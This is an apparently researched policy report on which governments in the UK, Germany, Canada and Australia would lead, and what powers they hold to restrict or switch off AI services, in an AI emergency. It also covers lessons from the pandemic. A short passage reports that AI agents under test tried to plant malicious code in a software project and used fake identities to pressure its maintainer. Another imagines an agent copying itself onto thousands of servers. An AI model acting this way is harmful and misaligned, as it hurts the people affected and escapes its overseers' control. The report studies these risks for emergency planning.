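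The ministry also promised a new legal framework with clear guidelines for crises outside a state of tension or defence, which could include AI emergencies. In July 2026 the federal government said it aimed to get the necessary bills through cabinet by 2027 and was not examining any amendment to the Basic Law.

This leaves little room to change who leads. The federal government has accepted that any new federal rules on civil protection must either serve civil defence or stay within Article 35. A law could still clarify how a Land asks for help and what federal bodies should prepare.

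The governing parties have also agreed to create a national crisis staff and a national situation centre. Officials were still developing the concepts for both in July. The crisis staff could settle disagreements between federal ministries during an AI emergency, but without a constitutional amendment it could only advise a Land on when to take its hospitals offline.

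## Who would lead in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland?

In the United Kingdom, who leads in an AI emergency depends on whether the matter is reserved or devolved. If a model harmed hospital patients, the Scottish Government, the Welsh Government or the Northern Ireland Executive would lead in its own nation. If an AI agent disabled the phone networks, the UK government would lead everywhere. UK ministers can also make emergency regulations that bind hospitals in all four nations without the consent of the devolved governments, though no UK government has ever done so. Germany's federal government has no such power in peacetime.

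### Applying the rule to AI

The Cabinet Office, which coordinates the UK government's crisis response, sets out the rule in its crisis management handbook, *The Amber Book* (2025). If the matter is devolved, the government of the affected nation leads the whole response there. If it is reserved, a UK department leads on the core problem, and the devolved government manages the consequences within its own powers. For example, if Great Britain's energy network failed, the UK energy department would lead, but the Scottish Government would decide what to do about schools without power.

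The UK government names a leader for each of 46 types of emergency in *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023). The table applies that list to five imagined AI events.

| Event | Scotland | Wales | Northern Ireland |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hospital model recommends wrong doses | Scottish Government | Welsh Government | Northern Ireland Executive |
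| An AI agent disables the mobile phone networks | UK government | UK government | UK government |
| An AI failure stops bank payments | UK government | UK government | UK government |
| Faulty AI software cuts off the electricity | UK government | UK government | Northern Ireland Executive |
| Fake official messages set off riots | Scottish Government | UK government | Northern Ireland Executive |

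Policing is devolved in Scotland and Northern Ireland but not in Wales, so the response to the riots would have a different leader in Wales. The Home Office in London is responsible for Welsh policing, while health, fire and ambulance services are devolved.

The devolution statutes mention internet services but not AI. The Scotland Act 1998 reserves "internet services" and "electronic encryption" alongside telecommunications, and the statutes for Wales and Northern Ireland contain similar entries. In Scotland and Wales, any subject that is not on the reserved list is devolved, but a law about AI may still fall under a reserved subject, because courts look mainly at a law's purpose. The Scottish Parliament could probably regulate how hospitals use AI models, since that law would be about health, but it probably could not make internet providers block a chatbot, since that law would be about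 internet services.

An AI emergency can involve both reserved and devolved matters. If a model recommends wrong doses in Scottish hospitals, the harm occurs in a devolved health service, but the cause might be a foreign cyberattack, which is a matter of national security and therefore reserved. The Scottish Government would look after the patients in either case, but whether officials classed the emergency as reserved or devolved would affect who leads on the cause and who pays. The UK government funds the response to reserved matters across the UK, and the devolved governments fund the rest from their own budgets, although the Treasury can agree to changes.

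If the two governments disagreed about the description, nobody would be responsible for settling the disagreement that night. *The Amber Book* says officials should try to avoid disputes and, if that fails, use an established procedure for disagreements between governments. That procedure is likely to be too slow for the first hours.

### Crisis centres in four capitals

In a severe crisis, the Cabinet Office activates COBR (the Cabinet Office Briefing Rooms), where UK ministers and officials coordinate the response. It normally invites devolved ministers when a crisis affects their nations, but they have no right to attend. When the matter is reserved, the Cabinet Office shares its situation reports with the devolved governments "where possible". Under the handbook's wording, UK officials could have withheld the details of December's cryptographic weaknesses from Edinburgh.

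The devolved governments have their own arrangements:

- In Scotland, the Scottish Government Resilience Room coordinates the response on behalf of ministers.
- In Wales, a committee of senior officials and outside experts assesses the emergency and advises ministers, and a coordination centre passes information between local responders and London.
- In Northern Ireland, a group of the most senior civil servants directs the response, and ministers meet as a crisis group only if they decide it is necessary.

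The Northern Irish arrangement has an advantage because the nation sometimes has no ministers, as happened for more than a year before February 2024. Northern Ireland's officials would also deal with their counterparts in the Republic of Ireland if the effects of an AI failure crossed the land border.

A devolved government that wants help from soldiers must send its request through the Scotland Office, the Wales Office or the Northern Ireland Office. These UK departments represent the UK government's interests in each nation, and the nations' interests in London. A hurried official in another department could easily consult the Scotland Office and believe that the Scottish Government had been told. The Cabinet Office warns against confusing the two.

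### The duties of local responders

The main statute on emergencies is the UK Parliament's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004*. Part 1 deals with preparation by local bodies. Those at the centre of most emergencies, such as councils, the emergency services and many health bodies, are Category 1 responders. They must:

- assess the risk of an emergency;
- keep plans for dealing with it and for continuing their own work;
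- publish those assessments and plans where this would help;
- maintain arrangements to warn, inform and advise the public.

The duties cover only emergencies that would seriously obstruct a responder's work or require it to find or move resources. Category 2 responders, which include electricity, railway and telephone companies, have a lighter duty to cooperate and share information.

This system differs in each nation. Scottish ministers make the detailed rules for Scottish responders, including the police. Welsh ministers can make them for Welsh councils, fire services and health bodies, but the police in Wales remain under UK rules. In Northern Ireland, the chief constable and telephone companies are on the list of responders, but the councils, fire service and hospital trusts are not and instead plan under the Executive's civil contingencies framework.

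Responders in England and Wales meet in local resilience forums, which cannot give their members orders. The police or fire service usually leads coordination during an emergency, according to the Cabinet Office's *Civil Contingencies Act 2004 Post-Implementation Review 2027* (2026), a call for views on the Act. In Wales, a chief constable might therefore chair a meeting where most of the others work for devolved services.

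AI developers are not on the list of responders. UK ministers could add one with the approval of both Houses of Parliament. As the Act is worded, Scottish ministers could also give Category 2 responder status to a company whose models Scottish hospitals rely on, if the Scottish Parliament approved. They could then make rules requiring the company to give health boards information on request. Welsh ministers could not do this, because they may add only devolved public authorities. Even a Scottish order would be hard to enforce against a company with no staff or property in the UK.

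Most central government bodies are not responders either. The Act covers UK ministers only for particular functions, such as coastal rescue, health protection and weather forecasting. A Scottish health board that suspected an AI-assisted attack could use Part 1 to seek information from a telephone company, but not from the National Cyber Security Centre.

Part 1 also lets Scottish ministers, in an urgent case, direct a Scottish responder in writing to carry out one of its functions to control an emergency. Welsh ministers have the same power over the responders on their list, and UK ministers have it over those in England. A direction lasts for up to 21 days. If a model failed in every Scottish hospital, Scottish ministers could probably use this power to make health boards return to paper records the same day. They might not need it, because ordinary health law already lets them give instructions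 to health boards.

### Would an AI failure count as an emergency?

The Act defines an emergency mainly by its effects. An event must threaten serious damage to human welfare or the environment, or be a war or an act of terrorism that threatens serious damage to the UK's security. As in Australia, government lawyers would therefore seldom have to classify the cause. The event can happen abroad, so a fault in a Californian data centre could qualify if it endangered people in Cardiff.

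There is a closed list of harms to human welfare. An event has to involve, or be capable of causing, at least one of these:

- loss of life, illness or injury;
- loss of homes or other property damage;
- interrupted supplies of food, water, fuel, energy or money;
- breakdowns in communication systems;
- interruptions to transport or health services.

A model that recommended wrong doses could injure patients and disrupt health services. An agent that shut down a mobile network would clearly disrupt "a system of communication". The sudden loss of a popular chatbot is a less certain case. The Act does not define the phrase, and a court might find that it excludes chatbots because people communicate with them rather than through them. The loss of a model that routes emergency calls or translates between doctors and patients would be more likely to count.

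The point may rarely matter, because the event must also threaten serious damage, and an AI outage on that scale would probably interrupt health care, transport or payments as well.

Data theft fits the definition badly. An agent that copied millions of patient records but left every hospital running would not directly cause any of the listed harms. The intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal would almost certainly have fallen outside the definition. UK ministers could, with the approval of both Houses, add disruption of AI services to the list for emergency powers, but they could not add data theft the same way.

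### Emergency regulations

Part 2 of the Act allows the UK government to make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament has voted on them. The King normally makes them on ministers' advice, but a senior minister can make them alone if waiting for the King would risk serious damage. Part 2 requires a threat to the UK, one of its four nations or an English region, whereas Part 1 also covers threats to a single town.

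The regulations can do nearly everything an Act of Parliament can, including on devolved matters. Ministers could requisition a data centre, change existing legislation or order every hospital in the UK to disconnect a model. They must first satisfy three conditions, known as the "triple lock":

- an emergency has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur;
- the new rules are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate some aspect of it, and the need is urgent;
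- the rules are appropriate and proportionate.

Necessity is easier to establish in the UK than under Canada's Emergencies Act, which requires that no other federal law can deal with the situation effectively. UK ministers can treat a new rule as necessary if using existing law would risk serious delay or might not work well enough, or if they cannot find out in time whether existing law would allow what they want. The last ground could be very useful in an AI emergency, when government lawyers might spend the first day working out which statutes apply to the model.

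Emergency regulations cannot introduce conscription, ban strikes or amend the Human Rights Act, and judges can strike them down. Breaking them carries a maximum prison sentence of three months, compared with five years in Canada, so they would do little to deter a foreign developer.

Ministers must put the regulations before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable. The regulations lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Even with approval, they lapse 30 days after ministers made them, although ministers can make new ones and ask Parliament again. If either House is not due to sit within five days, it must return early. The Scottish Parliament, the Welsh Senedd and the Northern Ireland Assembly have no vote on the regulations.

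### Consultation without consent

Before making emergency regulations that apply in a devolved nation, a senior UK minister must consult that nation's government. The minister can skip this step if they think urgency makes it necessary. Failing to consult does not invalidate the regulations, even if the minister had no such reason.

Devolved ministers cannot make emergency regulations under Part 2, because those powers are reserved. The Welsh Government would have to ask the UK Government for them, and could not stop the UK Government from using them in Wales. No devolved government has anything like a Canadian province's near-veto, even if the emergency is confined to its own nation.

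UK ministers would still have practical reasons to seek agreement. Scottish officials and health boards would have to carry out much of what the regulations required in Scotland, and they know how its hospitals work. The Cabinet Office advises departments to fit emergency regulations to each devolution settlement where relevant.

The regulations must also require a senior UK minister to appoint an Emergency Coordinator for each devolved nation where they apply, and a similar coordinator for each English region. The coordinators' main purpose is to help organise work under the regulations, and they must follow directions from senior UK ministers. The Act gives the devolved governments no say in these appointments.

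This could leave a Scottish health board dealing with both the Scottish government and a coordinator who answers to the UK government. UK ministers could reduce the confusion by using the regulations to give most of the new powers to Scottish ministers, which the Act allows. They could also choose a coordinator whom both governments trust. Nobody has held the post in a real emergency under Part 2, so we can only guess how well this would work.

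### Why no government has used Part 2

UK governments have preferred emergency powers written for particular sectors, such as energy and water. The Cabinet Office explains that Parliament has already examined whether those powers are proportionate, and that the people who use or obey them are familiar with them. The 30-day limit probably also discourages ministers from using Part 2 in a long crisis. During the pandemic, for example, they relied on public health law and a new statute.

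The Act's triple lock rules out emergency regulations if a sector law would work quickly and well, because the regulations would not be necessary. *The Amber Book* therefore requires the lead department to check whether it can achieve its aim by other means before proposing emergency regulations.

This preference makes less sense for AI, because Parliament has passed no general AI law. Devolved health ministers can give orders to hospitals, and telecommunications and cyber security law applies to some companies, but a developer whose model harms people through ordinary use might not be covered by any of these powers. Part 2 is therefore more likely to be useful in an AI emergency than in a flood. The Covid inquiry has recommended considering Part 2 for the early stages of a serious emergency, until Parliament can pass more specific legislation.

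### The lead department for AI

The UK government appoints a lead department for each kind of emergency, usually the one that already makes policy on the subject. The arrangement has no basis in statute. Ministers answer to Parliament for their departments' performance, but courts cannot enforce the lead department's role the way they can enforce a council's duty to plan.

The 2023 list of lead departments has no entry for AI, but it covers disruption to critical sectors from cyberattacks and "major software failure". It mostly assigns leadership according to the service that has failed. British officials would ask whether an AI event had affected hospitals, phones or banks. That is usually quicker to establish than whether the event was a cyber incident, which Australian officials would ask first.

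The British approach is less helpful when several services fail together, or when none has failed yet, for example if an AI agent had copied itself onto thousands of servers without interrupting anything. If it is unclear who should lead, the Cabinet Office advises the Prime Minister on who should, and coordinates the response until that is decided. It also takes a leading role in a crisis that affects the whole of government and society. Even then, a lead department still deals with the main problem, according to Civil Service World's *Crisis response handbook update sets out more prominent role for Cabinet Office*.

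These rules determine which UK department leads, but not whether the UK government or a devolved government should lead. The devolved governments also organise their own departments slightly differently.

In February 2026, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) maintained the UK government's register of AI risks, which includes loss of control. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament, Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) added that the National Risk Register treats AI as a "chronic risk", meaning a medium- to long-term challenge. Asked whether the next edition would include loss-of-control scenarios, Jarvis made no commitment. Local responders use the National Risk Register to decide what to plan for, and a chronic risk gives them no sudden event to rehearse.

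Responsibility for AI may have moved since the UK government drew up the 2023 list. The Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade, which did not exist then, jointly published the AI minister's speech of 12 October in *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026). It is unclear who now keeps the AI risk register, which a Scottish official would need to know in a crisis.

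Keeping a register also does not mean leading the response. In March 2026, DSIT answered a parliamentary question about how the government coordinated its preparations for a loss of control. The reply, *Artificial Intelligence* (Narayan, 2026), described research at the AI Security Institute and funding of up to 27 million pounds for alignment projects, but did not identify a coordinating body or a plan. This is fairly weak evidence that neither existed, because written answers are often brief and the government omits some risks from its public list for national security reasons.

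### What the AI Security Institute could do

The AI Security Institute is a government research organisation that tests advanced models. It was part of DSIT in August 2026 (Dunton, 2026, *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*). No published arrangement appears to make it the lead agency in an emergency or allow it to order a company to withdraw a model.

The institute would most likely act as an adviser. COBR has standing teams for policy, operations and information, and the Cabinet Office can add specialists to them. The institute's researchers could help explain what a model had done and whether it was likely to do it again. Devolved governments would need the same advice, since their hospitals might be using the model, but they would probably receive it through COBR.

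The institute could also be the source of an emergency. During its tests in late July 2026, AI agents tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and created fake identities to pressure the person maintaining it. In *Artificial intelligence update*, Narayan (2026) told Parliament in September about this and similar incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. If a test like this did serious damage, ministers would need technical advice from people whose own work was under investigation, so they would be wise to have another source of expertise ready.

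In October, the UK government announced further measures in *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (Cabinet Office, 2026). Its plans include changes to legislation and new incident response arrangements for AI threats, according to *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* (Muncaster, 2026). The devolved governments' role in these plans is unclear.

### The 2026 call for views

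Between 14 July and 4 October 2026, the Cabinet Office invited opinions on the Civil Contingencies Act for a review due in 2027. Its previous review, the *Civil Contingencies Act Post-Implementation Review 2022* (2022), recommended amending the legislation. The call for views does not mention AI, but several of its questions are relevant to an AI emergency.

The Cabinet Office asked what had resulted from national arrangements having no statutory basis, and whether to bring them under the Act. It considers the present model effective because departments with the right expertise are responsible for each risk. The main argument for change is that local bodies have legal duties and the departments above them mostly do not. A Welsh council must plan for emergencies, but no UK department has a matching duty under the Act to plan for an AI failure or warn the council of one. A House of Lords committee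 has also found the UK seriously underprepared and called for leadership from the top of government, according to Scottish Legal News' *Lord’s committee warns of UK’s grave unreadiness for emergencies*.

Statutes are slow to change, however. If Parliament had written the 2023 list of lead departments into law, the list would still have no AI entry, and some of the department names would probably be out of date. Parliament might do better to impose a general duty to name a lead for every serious risk and to share warnings with the devolved governments.

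The Cabinet Office asked whether the triple lock on emergency powers was still appropriate and how well the present rules suited Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, but it did not propose alternatives. Requiring the devolved governments' consent would protect them from an overbearing UK minister, but it could let one of them delay rules that all four nations needed. A more modest reform would narrow the urgency exception so that a minister had to at least telephone the devolved governments before signing. In an AI emergency, the call would take a few minutes, and the minister might learn how many Scottish hospitals depended on the model.

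Other questions covered whether Wales should have its own regulations under Part 1, as Scotland does, and whether any nation needed more organisations on its list of responders. Respondents could suggest AI or cloud computing companies in answer to the second question.

The devolved governments helped to write the questions about their own nations, but none appears to have published a response to the call for views. The UK government does not appear to have replied by 5 December either. It promised to reply by 27 December, 12 weeks after the closing date, or to explain the delay. Any change to the Act itself would need new legislation, so the current consultation rules will probably stay in force until after the 2027 review.

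## Which government can order an AI service restricted or switched off?

In Canada, Australia and the United Kingdom, central ministers hold most of the powers that could force a company to restrict an AI service. In Germany, much of that power belongs to the European Commission. Regional governments mainly control whether their own hospitals and offices use an AI service. Apart from the EU's AI Act, the relevant laws deal with telecommunications, cyber security and critical infrastructure, so officials would often have to respond to an AI emergency using a statute written for another purpose.

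### What an order could require

An order has to tell a particular company or public body to do a particular thing. There are four main possibilities:

- limiting access to a model, for example by closing accounts or disabling a dangerous feature, which the developer does;
- reversing an update, which the developer or software supplier does;
- isolating a service, which a hospital can do by disconnecting it and a telecommunications company by blocking traffic to it;
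- cutting off computing capacity, which a data centre or cloud company does.

Reversing an update usually causes the least disruption, because hospitals keep a working service. Isolation needs no help from the developer, but it protects only people on the networks that block the service. Cutting off computing capacity is the bluntest measure, because the same data centre may hold patient records. It may also fail to stop the model, because another copy may be running elsewhere. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone with enough hardware can run it, and an order to a single company cannot withdraw it.

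The table lists the main powers in each country.

| Country | Who can give the order | Trigger | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada, telecommunications | Industry Minister or Cabinet | Threat to the telecommunications system | In force since June 2026 |
| Canada, critical cyber systems | Cabinet | Need to protect a critical cyber system | Passed, but not in force in June 2026 |
| Australia, critical infrastructure | Home Affairs Minister, through the department | Serious incident that no other regulatory system can handle | In force |
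| UK, telecommunications | UK minister, through the regulator Ofcom | Threat to public safety, public health or national security | In force |
| UK, cyber security bill | UK minister | Risk to national security | Still a bill |
| Germany, AI models | European Commission | Commission finds the step necessary and appropriate | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Germany, network security | BSI | Security incident or danger to networks | In force since December 2025 |

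### Canada's telecommunications powers

Bill C-8, which received royal assent on 15 June 2026, amended Canada's *Telecommunications Act* (1993) with immediate effect. The Industry Minister can now order a telecommunications company to stop serving a specified person or business, though suspending service to an individual requires a specified technical threat. A developer in California may have no contract with a Canadian telecommunications company, and so no service to stop. But a catch-all provision lets the minister order such a company to do almost any other specified thing, which could presumably include blocking traffic to the developer's servers.

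These orders must be necessary to protect the telecommunications system. An AI agent attacking the mobile networks would clearly meet this condition, but a hospital model recommending wrong doses would not, because it endangers patients rather than the network. The Act also excludes the effects of lawful expression, so the minister could not block a chatbot merely for spreading alarming but legal claims.

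The provinces have no guaranteed part in the decision. The minister must notify them before making some older kinds of order under the Act, but not before making the new kinds. An order can also forbid anyone from revealing that it exists. A province's hospitals could therefore lose an AI service without its health ministry learning that Ottawa was responsible.

A company that disobeys faces a penalty of up to 10 million dollars, or 15 million for a repeat, according to the law firm Osler's guide *Canada's Bill C-8* (2026). The company can challenge the order in court, but the minister may withdraw secret evidence, and the judge must then decide without it. Osler adds that the legislation provides no independent lawyer to test the government's evidence in closed hearings.

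Bill C-8 also created the *Critical Cyber Systems Protection Act* (2026). Cabinet could use the Act to direct an operator, such as a bank, to take any reasonable measure to protect an important computer system, which would probably include disconnecting an AI model. The Act's first schedule covers telecommunications, banking, payment settlement, nuclear energy, federally regulated transport, and pipelines and power lines that cross provincial or national borders. It does not cover hospitals, and Cabinet cannot add most of them because they fall outside Parliament's legislative authority.

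The Act was not yet in force in mid-June, and the schedule of operators who must obey it was blank. The Government of Canada (2026) plans to phase it in. Once it applies, operators will have at most 72 hours to report an incident to the Communications Security Establishment, the federal cyber intelligence agency. Federal ministers and regulators may share confidential information with a province only under a written agreement. Provinces that want warnings about AI faults in banks or telephone networks would be wise to sign one before an emergency.

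### Australia's last-resort powers

The Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 covers eleven sectors, including energy, communications, health care, and data storage and processing. Parliament added last-resort powers for cyber incidents in 2021 and extended most of them to other hazards in 2024. A faulty AI update could therefore fall under the extended powers even if officials did not regard it as a cyber incident.

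Australia's Home Affairs Minister must first be satisfied that an incident is affecting, or is likely to affect, a critical asset and could seriously harm the country's social or economic stability, defence or national security. The minister must also find that no existing Commonwealth, state or territory regulatory system could deal with the incident effectively. The minister can then authorise the head of the department to demand information from the company. If the company is unwilling or unable to resolve the incident, the head of the department can direct it to act.

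In a cyber incident, the department can also ask the Australian Signals Directorate to intervene directly if the Prime Minister and the Defence Minister agree. Government technicians could then work on a private company's computers, a power that goes further than any in Canada's Bill C-8. An authorisation lasts for up to 20 days.

Whether AI computing falls within the Act depends mainly on its location and customers. A data centre in Sydney that runs a triage model for public hospitals would probably count as a critical data storage or processing asset, but one that only trains new models for a foreign developer probably would not. Computers outside Australia do not count, so if a Brisbane hospital used a model running in Oregon, the minister might be able to direct the hospital but not the data centre.

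In *Cyber Security Legislative Package*, the charity Good Ancestors asked a parliamentary inquiry in 2024 to make the definition explicitly include AI systems, models and related infrastructure. Parliament passed the amendments that year, apparently without this change. Naming AI would remove some doubt about domestic data centres, but it would not extend the government's powers to foreign ones.

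The requirement that no other regulatory system could work also protects the states. If the New South Wales health minister could tell the state's hospitals to stop using a model, the Commonwealth would find it hard to justify a last-resort direction to those hospitals.

Australian state authorities also have some access to a federal telecommunications power. The Telecommunications Act 1997 requires carriers to give Commonwealth, state and territory authorities the help they reasonably need to enforce criminal law or safeguard national security. Federal agencies have used this provision to have websites blocked. If criminals were using an AI service to attack hospitals, state police could ask carriers to block it without waiting for a Commonwealth minister to invoke the last-resort powers.

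A warning may be faster than any order. The Australian Department of Home Affairs' *2025 Review* (2026) reports that a cyber threat-sharing network for the health sector now covers more than 600 facilities. The network's members could probably pass on advice to disconnect a model the same day.

In *Horizon 2* (2025), Good Ancestors reported a survey of 64 specialists in AI, security, law and public policy, in which over 93 per cent rated Australia's measures against loss of control of AI inadequate. The charity campaigns for stronger AI laws, and the survey predates both the AI Safety Institute and the plan for an AI regulator, so it is limited evidence about the current measures.

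### The UK's cyber security bill

Under the Communications Act 2003, UK ministers can require Ofcom to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a communications network or service to protect public safety, public health or national security. These grounds are broader than Canada's. However, an AI model is not usually a communications service, so the power is better suited to a compromised network than to a hospital model that recommends wrong doses.

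The UK's existing network security regulations cover hospitals, energy, transport and cloud services. The *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) would extend them to large data centres and companies that manage other organisations' computer systems. It would also let a minister direct regulated organisations on national security grounds. In August 2026 the government proposed a further power to order essential services to stop using technology from suppliers it considers a security risk, according to MLex's *Tech suppliers tied to ‘hostile states’ face UK block* (2026).

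The bill entered the House of Lords in June 2026, and its committee stage began in September. ComplianceHub.Wiki (2026), a compliance website, forecast royal assent late in the year, with most practical effects only around 2028. The bill does not appear to have become law by 5 December, so ministers could not rely on its powers this winter.

Some UK MPs proposed an amendment that would let the government close data centres and computer systems if an AI system posed a "catastrophic risk" to lives, essential services or national security (Computer Weekly, *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*). The Cabinet Office rejected the idea on 11 September. It said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off" (Lloyd, 2026, *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’ to stop attack*).

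The British government argued that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would achieve little if the model remained available elsewhere, according to a BBC report relayed in Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). This is a good argument when an agent is attacking Britain from foreign servers. It is much weaker when British hospitals are using a faulty model, because disconnecting the hospitals from it would protect their patients whatever happened abroad.

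Ministers do not seem to oppose every restriction. A week before the rejection, Howse (2026) reported in *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* that they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that posed serious national security risks. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank, has proposed broader emergency powers. According to a summary by the law firm Burges Salmon, these would let the government demand information from AI companies, direct their actions and restrict access to their models.

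On 19 October the UK government tabled an amendment to help officials learn how AI cyber incidents happen and prevent repeats. Detailed rules and consultation with industry would follow, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, describes what appears to be the same clause as giving ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. A Scottish health board could learn from an inspection what had gone wrong with a model, but the inspection would not by itself take the model offline.

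Scottish and Welsh ministers already regulate the network security of their own health services under the existing regulations, and can order a health body to correct failings. Under the bill, a UK minister could still give a Scottish health board a national security direction.

### Germany and the EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies directly in Germany, and it treats general-purpose models differently from the products that companies build with them.

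The European Commission's AI Office oversees the models. Since August 2025, developers of the most capable ones have had to report serious incidents to it without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice, which Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have signed, sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model and ask the developer to reduce a risk. It can also ask the developer to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. Under the Act, this is a request, but a developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher. This is the most direct legal power over a model's developer that applies in any of the four countries, and neither Germany's federal government nor any Land holds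 it.

Article 73 sets a separate reporting duty for products that the Act classifies as high-risk. The provider has 15 days after learning of a serious incident to report it to the authority in the country where it happened. The limit falls to 10 days for a death and two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An incomplete first report meets the deadline, but even two days is a long time in an emergency.

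The EU has postponed much of this system. The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus amendments moved them to December 2027 for most standalone systems and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Just Security describes the package as softening and delaying parts of the Act. The duty to report incidents is in a different chapter, but it depends on the postponed definition of high-risk systems, so it probably has little practical force yet. For now, Germany therefore relies mainly on the developers of the largest models to report AI incidents.

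Medical devices already have their own reporting rules. If a dosing model counts as a device, its manufacturer reports serious incidents to a federal institute, which assesses the risk. The Länder supervise manufacturers and hospitals.

For many other AI products, the main German market surveillance authority is to be the Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), under an implementing bill that the federal cabinet approved in February 2026. A market surveillance authority can investigate a risky product and order the provider to correct or withdraw it by a deadline the authority sets, at most 15 working days away. If the provider does not comply, the authority can ban the product. Where the same company makes both the chatbot and the underlying model, the AI Office generally takes this role.

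These procedures are better suited to a product that has been giving bad advice for weeks than to an attack in progress, for which German cyber security law is quicker. The law implementing the EU's network security directive (NIS2) took effect in December 2025 and requires important companies and larger hospitals to send the BSI a first warning of a significant security incident within 24 hours. The BSI can order them to take measures against the incident, and can order large telecommunications companies to restrict or redirect harmful traffic.

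The Federation can therefore give hospitals some orders, although it cannot take command of them in a peacetime disaster. Its power covers network security, not medical care. If a model recommended wrong doses while every computer worked normally, the BSI would have a weak legal basis for ordering hospitals to disconnect it. Another 2026 statute, the KRITIS-Dachgesetz, implements an EU directive on the physical resilience of critical infrastructure. It requires operators to prepare for disruption but gives no one the power to switch off AI services.

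### What a regional government can do alone

A regional government's quickest option is to stop using the model. A provincial health ministry or a Scottish minister can generally tell public hospitals to return to paper records or an older program. In Germany this may be harder, because municipalities, churches and companies own many hospitals, and a Land would need authority under health, safety or disaster law to instruct them.

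The ministry also has to know where the model is used. Hospitals may have bought it as a hidden part of another company's scheduling or records software. Before a crisis, ministries could ask for a list of where it is used and test whether each ward can work without it.

Contracts can fill some of the gaps in public law. A state health department could require a supplier to:

- report dangerous faults within hours;
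- keep the previous version ready for reinstallation;
- preserve logs;
- provide a contact who answers at night.

These duties would rest on the supplier's own agreement, wherever the supplier is based, unlike an Australian or Canadian regulator's order. But a court may take months to award damages, and damages would not restore a hospital's service that night. The supplier may also have no right to impose the same duties on the model's developer. Several provinces or Länder buying together would be more likely to get such terms than one hospital.

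A region might also use its emergency statute against a local data centre. Ontario's cabinet can close premises during a declared emergency, and New South Wales officials can take control of property. In Germany, each Land makes its own police law, which generally allows officers to seize equipment to avert an immediate danger. Some Canadian provinces could also act through the main electricity company because they own it, as Quebec owns Hydro-Québec. The Scottish Government can do less, since it cannot make emergency regulations and data centres are not on its list of responders.

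Closing a data centre would stop only the work done there. It could help if an attacker was running an agent on those machines, but a large AI company could normally move its service to another site. The closure might also cut off a bank, a school system and the region's own patient records. If a telecommunications company owned the building, Canadian or Australian federal law could also limit what the province or state may do. A regional government would be better off asking the operator to isolate the customer or machines involved, and closing the site only if the operator refuses.

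National governments and the EU hold most of the power over networks and AI developers, but regions do more than deal with the effects, because they have a good deal of power over how AI is used. That may be all they need if a hospital's AI model is faulty. They depend much more on national governments or the EU when an outside agent is attacking their hospitals, because disconnecting their own AI tools would not stop it.

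### When the developer is in the United States

An Australian minister can have a service blocked in Australia, but cannot send officers to switch off a server in Texas. The same is true for Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom when the developer and its computers are in the United States. All four governments can put pressure on the company's local business, ask the company to cooperate, or ask the US government to act.

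The EU has the most leverage of this kind. The AI Act covers models sold in the EU wherever the developer is based, and a large fine would matter to a company with many European customers. But collecting a fine would take far longer than most emergencies last, so the threat is more useful for making companies prepare for an emergency than for making them act during one. The UK could gain some similar leverage through its October amendment, because the largest American developers have offices in London.

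The US government can act more directly. In June 2026 it ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using two of its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to SC Media UK's *What US AI Restrictions Mean For UK Security Leaders*, Anthropic had to disable the models. It restored access to Fable 5 on 1 July with nationality checks, but Mythos 5 remained available only to approved organisations. US officials can therefore remove an AI service from all four countries, even if their governments object. A security measure like this could cause an emergency in another country if hospitals there relied on the model.

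Two US congressmen proposed a more specific power in July. Their bill would let the US government shut down rogue AI models in an emergency, Scroxton (2026) reports in *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law*. Such a law could help the four countries if the US government agreed with them about the danger. If a model was harming German patients but working well for American customers, US officials might prefer a narrower measure or want more evidence. A German Land or a Canadian province would normally have to make its case through its national government.

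Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski at the University of Surrey propose that the UK prepare for a "foreign kill switch" by running advanced models locally and negotiating guarantees of access with other governments. They also recommend recording the possible loss of access in national risk registers and procurement terms. In June, the House of Commons voted 255 to 77 against requiring a government strategy on foreign technology, according to Valerie Vaz MP's account of the debate.

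Running a model locally would give a regional government more control over it. A province with a copy on its own servers could keep using it after a US order, depending on the licence, and could turn it off without asking anyone. But the developer might no longer be able to detect faults or reverse a bad update remotely, so the province would need its own engineers to do that.

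## Did central or shared control work better in the pandemic?

Neither worked consistently better. In Canada, Australia, Germany and the United Kingdom, regional governments made many of the Covid-19 rules, while the central government controlled the international border and provided most of the money. Governments that acted together could move quickly, but they could also make the same mistake at the same time. The official inquiries in the United Kingdom and Australia focused more on how early governments acted and how well they kept each other informed than on which level of government was in charge.

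### Canada's provincial responses

When Ottawa consulted the premiers about the Emergencies Act in April 2020, they opposed declaring an emergency, and the federal government did not declare one. The provinces relied on their own emergency and public health laws and closed schools and businesses on their own timetables. The four Atlantic provinces restricted entry from the rest of Canada. In July 2020 they opened the "Atlantic Bubble", which let their residents travel among the four provinces without quarantining.

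Canada's federal government closed the national border to most foreign travellers, paid income support and bought vaccines. It also sent soldiers to care homes in Quebec and Ontario after those provinces asked for help.

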